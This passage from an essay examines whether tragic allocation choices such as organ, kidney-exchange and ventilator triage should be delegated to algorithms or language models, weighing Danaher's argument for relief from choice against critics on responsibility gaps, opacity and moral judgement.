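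A formal review of the system followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a September 2025 draft, sets out many of the review's recommendations. The reviewers wanted a simpler score based on need, possibly including quality of life, and they didn't want age to count as an unadjusted variable. They also wanted patients to be able to calculate their scores and appeal against their priority. PSC Support was alarmed that some changes officials had already agreed to were still not in place after more than five years.

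In December 2025 Manas, the medical director for transplantation, announced in his *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was finished and that work to implement its proposals would begin. Ian Rowe, apparently the Rowe who co-wrote the critical letter, is one of the two people leading that work. The allocation policy that took effect two months earlier still used the benefit score.

Britain has gone from allocating by need to allocating by benefit and is now moving back towards need, much as Calabresi and Bobbitt would have predicted. The return to need won't settle how to treat age. If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same blood values, a score that ignores age will let some of them die so that younger people can have their operations earlier. Narayanan and colleagues would prefer to keep age in the score and either collect better data or adjust the results so that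 the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. Such an adjustment would require somebody to state what a fair distribution is, which everyone could avoid doing under the five-year limit.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

The designers of the liver score made moral choices while trying to predict survival. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) instead began by asking the public whom to favour.

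A kidney exchange helps patients who have a living donor with the wrong blood type. If Ann's husband can give to Ben, and Ben's sister can give to Ann, the two pairs swap. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Often several sets tie for the most. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both. Ordinary software chooses between the two swaps arbitrarily.

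Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should matter. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the question had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came second, and general health came third. Only 18 people mentioned dependants and seven mentioned contribution to society, both of which Seattle's dialysis committee had considered.

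The researchers used the top three answers to define eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 people each chose between the patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices in total. They picked the healthy young light drinker in 94 percent of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6 percent of the comparisons that included that one.

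A standard statistical model converts such choices into scores. If patients $i$ and $j$ have scores $p_i$ and $p_j$, the chance that a participant prefers $i$ is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

The healthy young light drinker got a score of 1, and the same patient with a history of skin cancer got 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81 percent of people would choose the first. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important, and nobody had asked the participants whether they would save one favoured patient instead of two others. So Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach that number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

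In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary and the adapted software both matched about 61.7 percent of pairs. But the ordinary software matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the adapted version matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O blood and can accept only a type O kidney.

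The rule for breaking ties matters because these patients face it repeatedly. Suppose a patient competes with one newcomer each month for a single place. If chance decides, she has a 1 in 64 chance of losing six times in a row, but if the newcomers always have higher scores, she is certain to lose all six. When the researchers replaced the scores with numbers that differed by a tiny fraction but kept the same order, the results hardly changed. The size of a weight matters in the Munich planner, but the outcome of a tie-break of this kind depends almost entirely on the order of the scores.

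The adapted software saved about as many people as before, but it used strangers' opinions to decide who received some of the kidneys, including a fairly strong preference against drinkers. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and would want doctors, patients and donors involved. Involving them would improve the ranking, but patients ranked low could still object that the earlier, arbitrary choice had treated them as equals.

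### Ventilator scores in the pandemic

Liver and kidney programmes had years to work out their rules, but in the spring of 2020 hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators within weeks. Many American states planned to rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which doctors had devised in the 1990s to describe how ill an intensive-care patient was. It gives up to four points each for failure of the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting, for a maximum of 24. New York State's 2015 guidelines put anyone with more than 11 points in the lowest priority group, and used random selection among patients of equal priority.

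The plans used the score to predict death, but it predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly. In 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues studied the scores that 675 American patients had just before doctors put them on ventilators. When a patient who died was compared with a randomly chosen survivor, the one who died had the higher score only about 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Age alone was a better predictor, at 66 percent. All the patients had failing lungs, so the score probably had little to distinguish them by.

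A hospital that wanted to save the most lives would therefore have done better to rank patients by age, which many people consider the least acceptable basis for refusing treatment. A forecast only slightly better than a coin toss also undermines the usual defence of such scores, which is that the patients turned away were likely to die anyway. A lottery would at least have given those patients an equal chance.

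Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found in 2021 that the score overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. The kidney points are one likely reason. They depend on a blood test that can be abnormal for years in people with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Under New York's guidelines, a patient with ten points from other organs and two from long-standing kidney disease would fall into the lowest-priority group, even if the kidneys had little to do with the current illness.

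Hospitals seem rarely, if ever, to have formally used these rules to refuse someone a ventilator. Researchers could therefore find the faults in old records before hospitals had used the scores to decide many cases. The liver score, by contrast, had been used to rank patients for years before its cancer problem was discovered.

### Language models as triage officers

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could make such choices. The user describes the patients in ordinary words and asks who should be treated, so no one has to fit a survival curve or conduct a survey first.

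*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of several prominent models with those of people deciding which patient should get a kidney. The models differed sharply from people in how they ranked patients' characteristics. They also rarely expressed indecision. People sometimes prefer to toss a coin, but the models usually picked a patient even when the researchers offered them that option.

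The second result may be more worrying. If two patients have equally strong claims, a model that always chooses must be relying on something else, perhaps something as trivial as the order of their names. Freedman and colleagues guarded against this in their survey by reversing the order of the patients for half the participants. A hospital could do the same with a model, and also reword each case several times. If the answer changed, a patient's treatment would depend on the order or wording of the notes.

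Dickerson and colleagues could often correct both problems by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on a small number of human choices. This brings back the difficulty with public opinion, because a model that learned from the survey participants would learn to give lower priority to heavy drinkers. It would also be harder to inspect than a list of eight scores.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) used hypothetical cases to study the models' limitations, and notes in its ethics statement that it does not endorse using the models for real medical decisions.

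Other researchers want models to match the decisions of a chosen person instead of the public's. In 2022 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment. It aims to build systems for emergencies such as mass-casualty events, where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. It also aims to find out whether people will delegate more readily to a system that decides as they would.

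*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) offers one way to test such matching. Its dataset describes medical emergencies and labels the possible decisions by the traits they reveal in the person making them, such as a high or low aversion to risk. The traits also include fairness, utilitarianism, and "moral desert", the idea that people should get the treatment they deserve. The researchers chose these traits partly from interviews with triage experts.

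*ALIGN* (2025) shows how an instruction can change whom a model treats first. In its example, a thief and someone who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more severely. The model would normally treat the thief first, but when told to give great weight to moral desert, it chooses the other person because he has more "moral merit".

This works much like the ethical knob for cars, except that a passenger who turns the knob has his own life at stake, while a medic who chooses a high setting for moral desert risks only other people's lives. Most doctors would reject that setting for emergency care, and the thief cannot object to it. The instruction is in plain words, which helps because an inspector can read it, as she could read a weight in the Munich planner.

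The model's explanations are less useful for checking. *DecisionFlow* (2025) includes a prompt that describes the model as assisting with triage "in a military medical setting", assigns it an ethical stance, and requires it to reason from that stance before giving the number of its answer. An explanation produced this way shows what the stance can be used to justify, but not whether the stance was a good one or whether the model would have chosen differently without it.

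So far these studies mainly show that instructions can change a model's choices. Researchers can easily score whether a model picks the answer labelled "high fairness", but they can't learn from a set of written scenarios whether medics would trust the model or whether more of the wounded would live.

### Who can change the result

A transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer each offer of a liver, and the surgeon makes the final decision to operate. This seems to provide a human check that a self-driving car lacks, because the car changes course too quickly for anyone to review its choice first.

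A surgeon's power to decline a liver is a limited check on the algorithm that ranks patients. When NHS Blood and Transplant offers a liver to a named patient, the centre can accept it only for that patient. If the surgeon decides the liver is unsuitable, it goes to the next person in the ranking. She can't give it to somebody else on her list who she thinks needs it more. She can decide whether the liver suits the named patient, but she can't change the comparison that put him ahead of everyone else.

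Officials impose this restriction because they want all centres to apply the same criteria, and with good reason. A surgeon knows her own patients but not the patients they compete with, so a general right to override the score would favour patients with persuasive doctors. Lack of time doesn't explain the restriction, because exceptions are possible even for patients in the greatest danger, who may have only days to live. Their surgeon may ask to take a liver out of order if she first discusses it with the surgeons of the patients ahead. Officials also relaxed the rule from March to July 2020 because of the pandemic, letting centres use a named patient's liver for other patients.

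Doctors have more freedom to choose who receives a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped, because the system offers these livers to centres instead of named patients. They made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so a younger patient who bypasses the ranking by accepting one takes on a risk that patients at the top mostly avoid.

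An appeal would let someone other than the patient's own doctor review her case. A national panel already hears appeals about who may join the waiting list, but winning one doesn't give the patient higher priority. The reviewers propose appeals about priority itself. A patient who is still waiting can benefit from a correction, whereas a court can only compensate a pedestrian's family after a self-driving car has killed her. But the patient must be able to find out her score and get an answer before she becomes too ill for surgery.

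She is also an identified person, often with a charity to speak for her. The engineers who set a car's distance from cyclists will never hear from the cyclist whom a wider gap would have saved. Meredith could see what was happening to her and tell a newspaper, and that attention helped make the five-year limit a public issue. But she had no one to hold to account when a particular liver went to someone else. The surgeon who accepted it would have been responsible for the patient on the operating table, with no reason to look at Meredith's record.

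## The case for delegating: relief from the burden of choice

When livers went to patients ranked above Sarah Meredith, no doctor had compared her with them and turned her down. Writers on automation usually treat such cases as defects. They call them responsibility gaps, where a machine causes harm and it wouldn't be fitting to hold anyone responsible. Danaher argues that these gaps are sometimes worth having, because machines can make tragic choices without suffering as people do.

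### Three ways to cope

His argument starts from the claim that tragic choices are everywhere. Somebody who gives to a deworming charity abroad can't give the same money to a homelessness charity at home. She may show that deworming buys more quality-adjusted life years per dollar, but her choice has still prolonged the suffering of homeless people. Public bodies face the same problem whenever they divide a budget between health and education.

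Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways, each with a drawback. One is to deny the conflict, which he calls illusionism. For example, people who say they care about animals may eat factory-farmed pork and avoid thinking about the contradiction. This keeps them cheerful and able to act, since someone who brooded over every regret might never decide anything. But they have to ignore the truth, and the illusion can collapse if somebody keeps pointing out the conflict.

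Another way to relieve the burden of choice is to delegate. Two farmers may agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what fairness requires, so they ask an arbitrator. She settles the argument by deciding for them, since just telling them to divide it fairly would leave them with the same problem. But somebody else now has the burden. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to. People who always delegate may also get out of practice at making moral judgements.

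The last way is to make the choice and accept responsibility for it. Most people admire this, but Danaher thinks others are quick to blame the chooser. When no option is right, they can end up punishing the chooser for not sharing their intuitions. He cites the researcher M. C. Elish, who describes the users of automated cars as "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for systems they didn't design.

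Delegating to a machine can relieve the moderator without passing the burden to someone else, because the machine can settle the conflict without distress. But the burden returns if people trace the outcome back to whoever chose to use the machine. Danaher is thinking mainly of responsibility before the event. A doctor is relieved of the burden when she can say in advance that the choice isn't hers, and it then makes no sense to blame her afterwards.

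He limits the argument to tragic choices. In his view, people should delegate only to a system that they are confident is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs, and they should keep enough hard choices for themselves to stay capable of making them. He also assumes that the machine doesn't suffer, which he considers a safe assumption for present technology.

The moderators are a weak example, because much of their distress comes from what they see and would remain even if every decision were easy. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, extends the example to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage. These examples give good reasons to automate painful work, at least if the machine does it equally well, as she assumes. But the argument about tragic choices needs evidence that choosing is itself painful.

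### Parents who chose and parents who did not

Some evidence comes from a paper also called *Tragic Choices*, in which Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) compared American and French parents whose newborns had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents made that decision themselves, while in France the doctors made it and assumed the parents' consent.

The interviews came from a larger project in which researchers observed intensive-care units for newborns for over 18 months and interviewed 75 parents and 60 clinicians. An earlier paper from that project, Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry*, reported that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care than American parents and coped better with a death. But that comparison mixed minor decisions with grave ones, and babies who recovered with babies who died. Botti and colleagues therefore selected 19 interviews,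 nine American and ten French, in which the decision and the outcome were the same.

The American parents often spoke of guilt. One, whom the researchers call Sharon, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents expressed guilt, even indirectly. But neither group was content with its role. Several Americans were glad to have taken part but wished they hadn't had to decide, while some of the French thought doctors shouldn't decide alone. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening.

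These interviews can't show that choosing caused the guilt. French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, and American parents dealt with medical teams that kept changing. Orfali and Gordon were unsure whether the Americans needed less autonomy or better-organised care. In the researchers' profiles, eight of the ten French parents were married, compared with three of the nine Americans, and three French parents had a baby whose twin survived, compared with one American. The researchers also contacted parents only two or three months after the death, and Delphine, a French mother who felt she had been courageous, said, "Maybe it will come after."

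Botti and colleagues knew about most of these problems, so they ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. Each student imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage who was on a ventilator. Some had to choose between continuing treatment and withdrawing it, and others read that the doctors had chosen. The researchers assigned these roles at random, so differences in culture or family could no longer explain the results. The students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how strongly they felt emotions such as distress and guilt.

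| | Students who chose | Students whose doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, doctors explain both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Study 1, doctors don't mention the alternative | | 7.53 |
| Study 2, doctors continue treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| Study 3, no recommendation | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Study 3, doctors call withdrawal the only thing left to do | 6.81 | 6.89 |

In the first study, choosing made students feel worse than having doctors explain both options and then decide. The difference is modest. If we picked one student from each group at random, the chooser would feel worse about 63 percent of the time. Doubt doesn't seem to explain it, because the choosers were more confident that the decision was right. The second study found a similar difference when the doctors continued treatment, including among students who would have withdrawn it.

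These results support Danaher's premise that choosing adds a burden of its own, though students imagining a baby for class credit may not feel what bereaved parents feel. The third study supports him less. When the doctors said that the only thing left to do was withdraw treatment, students who still had to choose felt about the same as those who didn't. Botti and colleagues think the advice made the choosers feel less like the cause of the death. The gap closed partly because the students who didn't choose felt worse, but the result suggests that a clear recommendation may relieve some of the burden. A machine could give that recommendation and leave the choice, and the responsibility, with a person.

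The study also didn't test delegation itself. Neither the French parents nor the students handed the choice to a doctor, because they never had it. Someone who could decide but asks a machine to do it has still made a decision, and may feel guilty about it. In the first study, students who had to choose hated it, rating it 1.60 out of 9 on average. But when asked how much they would rather have had the doctors decide, they gave an average rating of only 2.74. People may want relief from a tragic choice and still be unwilling to give it up.

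The researchers also did not measure how the French doctors felt. This matters because Danaher argues that a machine would spare the person who would otherwise make the decision in the parents' place.

### Whether a lottery would do as well

One objection is that a coin doesn't suffer either. Danaher takes it from the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who defend lotteries for disputes in which the competing claims are equally strong and time is short. If three sailors on a raft that can carry only two draw lots, nobody has to judge whose life is worth least.

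Danaher agrees that societies should often use lotteries, and points out that computers are good at running large ones. But he thinks some choices should be based on reasons. A health service that divides money among hospitals and treatments has to consider far more facts than any official can hold in mind, and the competing claims for money are rarely equal. A learning system can find patterns in data that a lottery would ignore.

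This reply is sound, but it changes the argument. A lottery relieves the chooser just as well as a learning system does, so the reason to prefer the system is that it should make better decisions. Using the system also brings back some of the burden, because somebody must first choose its goal for dividing the money, such as the most years of life or the fewest early deaths. The official who sets that goal has already made much of the tragic choice.

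### The decision to delegate

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further. As Danaher reports his view, delegating a choice never reduces the delegator's responsibility for the result. Suppose a hospital's managers let a machine allocate their budget, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible if they had allocated the money themselves, and it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them, since delegating was how they chose to settle the matter.

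Danaher gives three replies. First, delegating a choice is morally distinct from making it, so the managers can be right to delegate even if no allocation is right. Likewise, the farmers aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. Second, anyone who appreciates how tragic the choice is should be slow to blame the people who delegated it. Third, he denies that anybody ought to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, so delegating it to a machine doesn't remove any responsibility that someone should have had.

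The comparison with the farmers holds only partly. The farmers can leave the decision to the arbitrator because she takes responsibility for it, and they can complain about her if she has taken a bribe. The managers have no such person. Delegating also becomes more like choosing over time. In the first year the managers may not know whom the machine will disadvantage, but after a year they can check. If they find that it has cut funding for dementia care by a third and they renew the contract, they have come close to making that cut themselves.

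His last reply is the most important, but it may weaken the case for using machines. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, then a doctor who makes one without a machine doesn't deserve it either, and society could simply stop blaming her. Danaher answers that people find the habit of blaming hard to break, and that machines could be the "disruptive force" that breaks it. That is possible, but it makes delegation a remedy for other people's unfairness. Legal protection for doctors who follow an agreed procedure might serve the same purpose, although it wouldn't stop a doctor from blaming herself.

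### Agency laundering

If people get used to excusing whoever uses a machine, companies will take advantage of it. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term agency laundering for obscuring one's responsibility for an outcome by delegating the decision. Their example, which Danaher discusses, is Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. The company promised changes but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Yet it controlled how the system was used and profited by not paying people to approve each advertisement.

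Danaher replies that laundering is wrong only if somebody ought to have been responsible, and that nobody should be responsible for tragic choices. He accepts that companies may call a choice tragic to escape blame, so he wants people to debate openly, before they delegate, whether the choice really is tragic and whether relief is worth the loss of human agency. If the machine then does serious harm that nobody expected, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

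Facebook's case falls outside his argument because the company could have refused the advertisements without causing anybody a grave loss. A hospital is a harder case. Suppose its directors buy five ventilators instead of eight and spend the savings on a new entrance hall. In the next epidemic, a program ranks the patients, and the directors truthfully say that every possible ranking was terrible. But their first-order determination, how many ventilators to buy, helped make every ranking terrible. A debate about whether the ranking is tragic could easily miss that decision because it takes the number of ventilators as given. Delegating the second-order determination, how to rank the patients, can be legitimate only if the directors remain responsible for the shortage.

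The insurance fund resembles the one Calabresi and Al Mureden discuss for driverless cars, and it has a weakness. Suppose two carmakers each have half the market, and one's cars kill 30 people a year while the other's kill 10. If each contributes according to market share, each pays for 20 deaths, so the more dangerous company pays for ten fewer than it caused. Charging each company for its own crashes would correct this, but somebody would have to investigate who caused each crash, and that is a good part of holding a company responsible.

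### Trade-offs in the open

The last objection Danaher considers is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. It comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that scored how likely defendants and prisoners were to reoffend. Courts and officials in some American states used the scores to help decide whom to release on bail or parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the program wrongly rated black people as high-risk more often than it did white people. The makers replied, and academics who joined the dispute found that no score can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once.

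Suppose a program flags people at high risk of reoffending in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60 percent | 60 percent |
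| Share of harmless people flagged | 40 percent | 10 percent |

A defender of the program can say that a flag means the same thing in both groups and that the program catches reoffenders equally often. A critic can say that a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to stay in jail. Both are right, and a better programmer couldn't satisfy them both. Let $p$ be the share of a group who reoffend, $t$ the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and $v$ the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then the flagged reoffenders make up $tp$ of the group, all flagged people make up $tp/v$, and the share of harmless people flagged is

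$$f = t \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $t$ and $v$ are the same for both groups and $p$ differs, then $f$ must differ too, unless the program flags no reoffenders or never flags anyone wrongly.

A judge without a program faces the same conflict, but she can settle it by intuition without anyone seeing how, whereas a programmer has to pick a threshold. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues count this as a benefit because it brings discrimination into the open. But it is a difficulty for Danaher's argument. If a program forces officials to state that they will jail more harmless people from one group, it makes the choice more of a burden to them.

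Danaher grants that some systems do this, but says designers can avoid it. A learning system can combine all the considerations into one decision without revealing how it weighs them, much as a person does. Although most writers want such systems to be explainable, he thinks opacity is sometimes better for tragic choices, because it gives people relief that a stated trade-off would take away.

The best case for opacity is the one Calabresi and Bobbitt made for juries, which can act on a preference without announcing it as a rule. But opacity is hard to defend under one of Danaher's own conditions, that people should delegate only if they are confident that the system takes account of the moral trade-offs. To gain that confidence, somebody has to find out how the system makes those trade-offs. A tester can do this from outside, as researchers did with the British liver score, whose cancer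 problem would otherwise have gone undiscovered. Officials have no grounds for confidence without such tests, but if the tests succeed, they know what the trade-off is and lose the relief that delegating gave them.

The experiments with students give another reason for doubt. Students felt better when doctors decided for them, but only if the doctors had explained both options. Those who heard nothing about the alternative felt as bad as those who chose for themselves. The parallel with an opaque machine is inexact, because the machine would hide how it weighed the options but not necessarily the options themselves. Still, the French parents accepted the doctors' authority partly because they felt informed. One mother, Nora, said, "There wasn't any ambiguity, there wasn't anything left unsaid."

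Opacity also relieves the wrong person, because the official no longer has to think about the trade-off, while the defendant in jail still bears its result and now can't challenge it. Keeping oneself ignorant of a conflict sounds more like illusionism than delegation, and of the three ways of coping that Danaher describes, he considers illusionism the least morally attractive.

### Whether there is a gap

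All of this assumes that a machine can leave a gap in responsibility. Danaher, following a report for the European Commission, distinguishes several kinds of gap. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm, or nobody willing to take that duty on. A society could close some of these gaps and leave others open. For instance, his insurance fund would pay victims without anybody taking the blame.

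In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility, not too little. On his view, a person is answerable for harm if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. He uses Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and the accident happened anyway.

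Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A father who has good reason to take his children to the beach but doesn't manage to still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. For the lorry driver, the next best thing to not hitting the child includes answering to the family. This is close to the idea of a moral remainder, though it applies to accidents as well as dilemmas.

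An automated car puts several people in the position a driver would otherwise occupy alone. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, as do any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. Nobody can realistically hold them all to account, and it would be unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that someone suitable could volunteer to answer to the victims, which would give them a person to turn to without unfairly singling anyone out.

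If Kiener is right, Danaher's first premise counts against Danaher's own conclusion. Danaher holds that a choice is tragic because an obligation to the losing patient remains after it is made. Kiener holds that everyone who develops or uses a system has an obligation to guard against the harms it normally risks. Together, these claims suggest that somebody owes the patient an answer, whether a person or a machine made the choice. The argument applies directly to self-driving cars, but applying it to organs takes an extra step, because a patient who misses out on a liver dies of his disease, and Kiener sets aside harm by omission.

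Danaher could accept much of this. Saying "we designed the ranking with care, and we are sorry" is a far lighter burden than believing that one has killed someone. The most defensible version of his view would leave no one to blame but keep the duty to explain. That would mean giving up deliberate opacity, since people can't explain a trade-off they have arranged not to know about.

Others doubt that machines create a new kind of problem. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is really one of two older problems, in which either many people each contributed a little or responsibility belongs to a group and not to its members. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes the ethical failures of AI to human design choices and arrangements for accountability. By contrast, *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent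 Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role that people and machines can share within one system, though it is unclear what a bereaved family would gain from assigning part of the responsibility to a machine.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), think the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about what responsibility is. Some writers hold that a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as how much control and knowledge she had, and that others should blame her only if those facts are in place. Others follow the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who thought responsibility depends on the practice of holding one another responsible, through resentment and similar attitudes. The first group can ask whether a machine leaves anyone with enough control, while the second sees responsibility as a practice that people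 can adapt. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who combined Strawson's view with belief in a responsibility gap.

They put Danaher in the first group because his 2016 paper ties responsibility to an agent's capacities. His later argument is harder to place. He says that once we accept that a choice isn't ours to make, later blame is illegitimate, which seems to imply that a society can create a gap by changing its practices. It can't if responsibility depends on control and knowledge, because managers who can foresee what their machine will do remain responsible, whatever everyone agrees to say. If responsibility depends on practices, a gap is possible, but then the society must decide whether it wants one, and the people who lose under the machine's choices should have a say.

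### Accuracy, consistency and speed

A simpler argument for delegating is that a machine may do the job better. Kiener observes that AI already outperforms people in some fields, such as medical diagnosis, and may soon drive more safely than they do. This argument does not depend on relieving anyone's distress or on a gap in responsibility. A hospital could use the better system and still hold its managers responsible for every result.

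Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of patients, one would survive only if treated, and the other would die either way. Doctors identify the right patient to treat 60 times and a program does so 75 times, so using the program saves 15 more lives. Few people would give up those lives to have a human decide. If the doctors were the more accurate ones, equally few would accept 15 more deaths to spare them some guilt. The argument from burden can therefore favor a machine that performs about as well as a person, but it can hardly justify using a worse one.

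In that example, though, everyone agrees on the right answer, so a program's accuracy can be measured against it. If both patients would survive with treatment, one for five years and the other for thirty, a perfect prediction of this would not establish who should be treated. The organ-failure scores that American states planned to use in the pandemic were also poor predictors. Where a program does predict better, a doctor can use its forecast and still make the choice herself, although she may lose part of the benefit by overruling it when she shouldn't.

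Consistency matters more in tragic choices than elsewhere because these choices already strain the value of equality, which unequal treatment violates. A fixed program ranks identical patients the same way in different cities, whereas mock juries that heard identical evidence reached different decisions. But the program also repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. Suppose each hospital wrongly rejects one patient in ten. If hospitals err independently, a patient who applies to three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If all three use the same program, the chance is 1 in 10. However, officials who find the fault can correct it everywhere with one update, which they can't do with the habits of a thousand doctors.

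Speed is the strongest reason to let a machine act alone. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, but less than 3 metres if its software reacts in 0.2 seconds. No person could approve the manoeuvre in time. Surgeons have much longer to answer an offer of a liver, so speed is a weaker reason to take that decision away from them. Even with the car, people can take their time choosing the rule that governs its reaction.

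## The case against delegating: judgement, regret and answerability

Danaher recommends machines for tragic choices partly because they don't suffer when they make one. His critics think this is a reason not to let machines make such choices. A program that feels nothing about a patient's death may be unable to judge whether the patient should have had the treatment, or to regret the death afterwards. Philosophers developed much of this criticism in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, so it may not all apply to cars and hospitals.

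### Acting for moral reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. Danaher set out their argument in a blog post, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). They argue that machines can't exercise moral judgement, because machines work from instructions and moral judgement isn't codifiable, meaning that nobody could reduce it to a complete list of principles.

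Opponents of delegating rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part." Suppose a program ranks patients for a liver by medical need and breaks ties by time on the waiting list. A surgeon knows that one of two tied patients joined the list later only because the hospital lost his referral for a month. Nearly anyone would think this matters. The committee that wrote the rule could add a clause about lost referrals, but the next patient might have joined late because he was nursing his wife. McDowell thinks there will always be another such case, however careful the committee is.

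Danaher doubts that anyone could persuade everybody to give up these weapons by proving that moral judgement can't be codified. He also points out that a learning system doesn't need the list of principles, since it infers its own from sample cases.

Purves and colleagues also argue that a machine would not act for the right reasons, even if it always gave the right answer. They accept that it may make fewer factual mistakes and carry out good decisions more reliably. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so only 5 percent of the time. Purves and colleagues reply that the weapon would still lack the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who obeys the laws of war without caring about the people those laws protect. Most people would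 be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even if it behaved well. But Purves and colleagues treat the lack of right reasons as a strong objection that other considerations can outweigh, so they don't rule out a weapon that makes far fewer mistakes.

Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Similarly, a doctor may favour a patient who reminds her of her brother, while a program has no such attachments. But this is less reassuring if the program learned from the records of prejudiced doctors, because it can repeat their pattern of decisions without sharing their motives.

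The argument has little force against a self-driving car itself. Most of the drivers in Lucifora and colleagues' simulator hit the child before they had time to consider any reason for doing so. If a reflex involves no moral judgement, a car that replaces it doesn't take any away. The judgement comes earlier, when people choose the rule the car will follow. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, similarly thinks that people do all of the ethics in such systems, and that designers or users are responsible for whatever the machine does, even in situations they couldn't foresee. Where the stakes are high enough, he counts that as a strong reason not to use AI.

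Sparrow's own argument is that moral problems belong to particular people. In his main example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. With intensive treatment he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it he will die, and his organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him to Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a garage decide how to fix his car. Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles are being sensible but Adam is being shallow, and that any remorse Adam later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

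Sparrow is surely right about Adam, who is deciding about his own father. The argument is weaker for a surgeon choosing between two strangers. Sparrow says people sometimes admire someone who declares that a decision is hers alone and nobody else can tell her what to do, but patients on a waiting list would be alarmed to hear a surgeon say this. They want any competent surgeon to reach the same answer, much as Brian wants any accountant to reach the same figure. So the more a choice depends on a public role, the less Sparrow's argument counts against letting a machine apply an agreed rule, though it counts heavily against letting a machine choose the rule.

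### What language models change

When Purves and colleagues published their argument in 2015, no machine could discuss a moral problem in ordinary language. A hospital could now tell a language model about the lost referral in a sentence, and the model would very likely treat it as relevant even though nobody had written a rule about referrals. This weakens the claim that a machine needs a complete list of principles, but it doesn't show that the model judges well.

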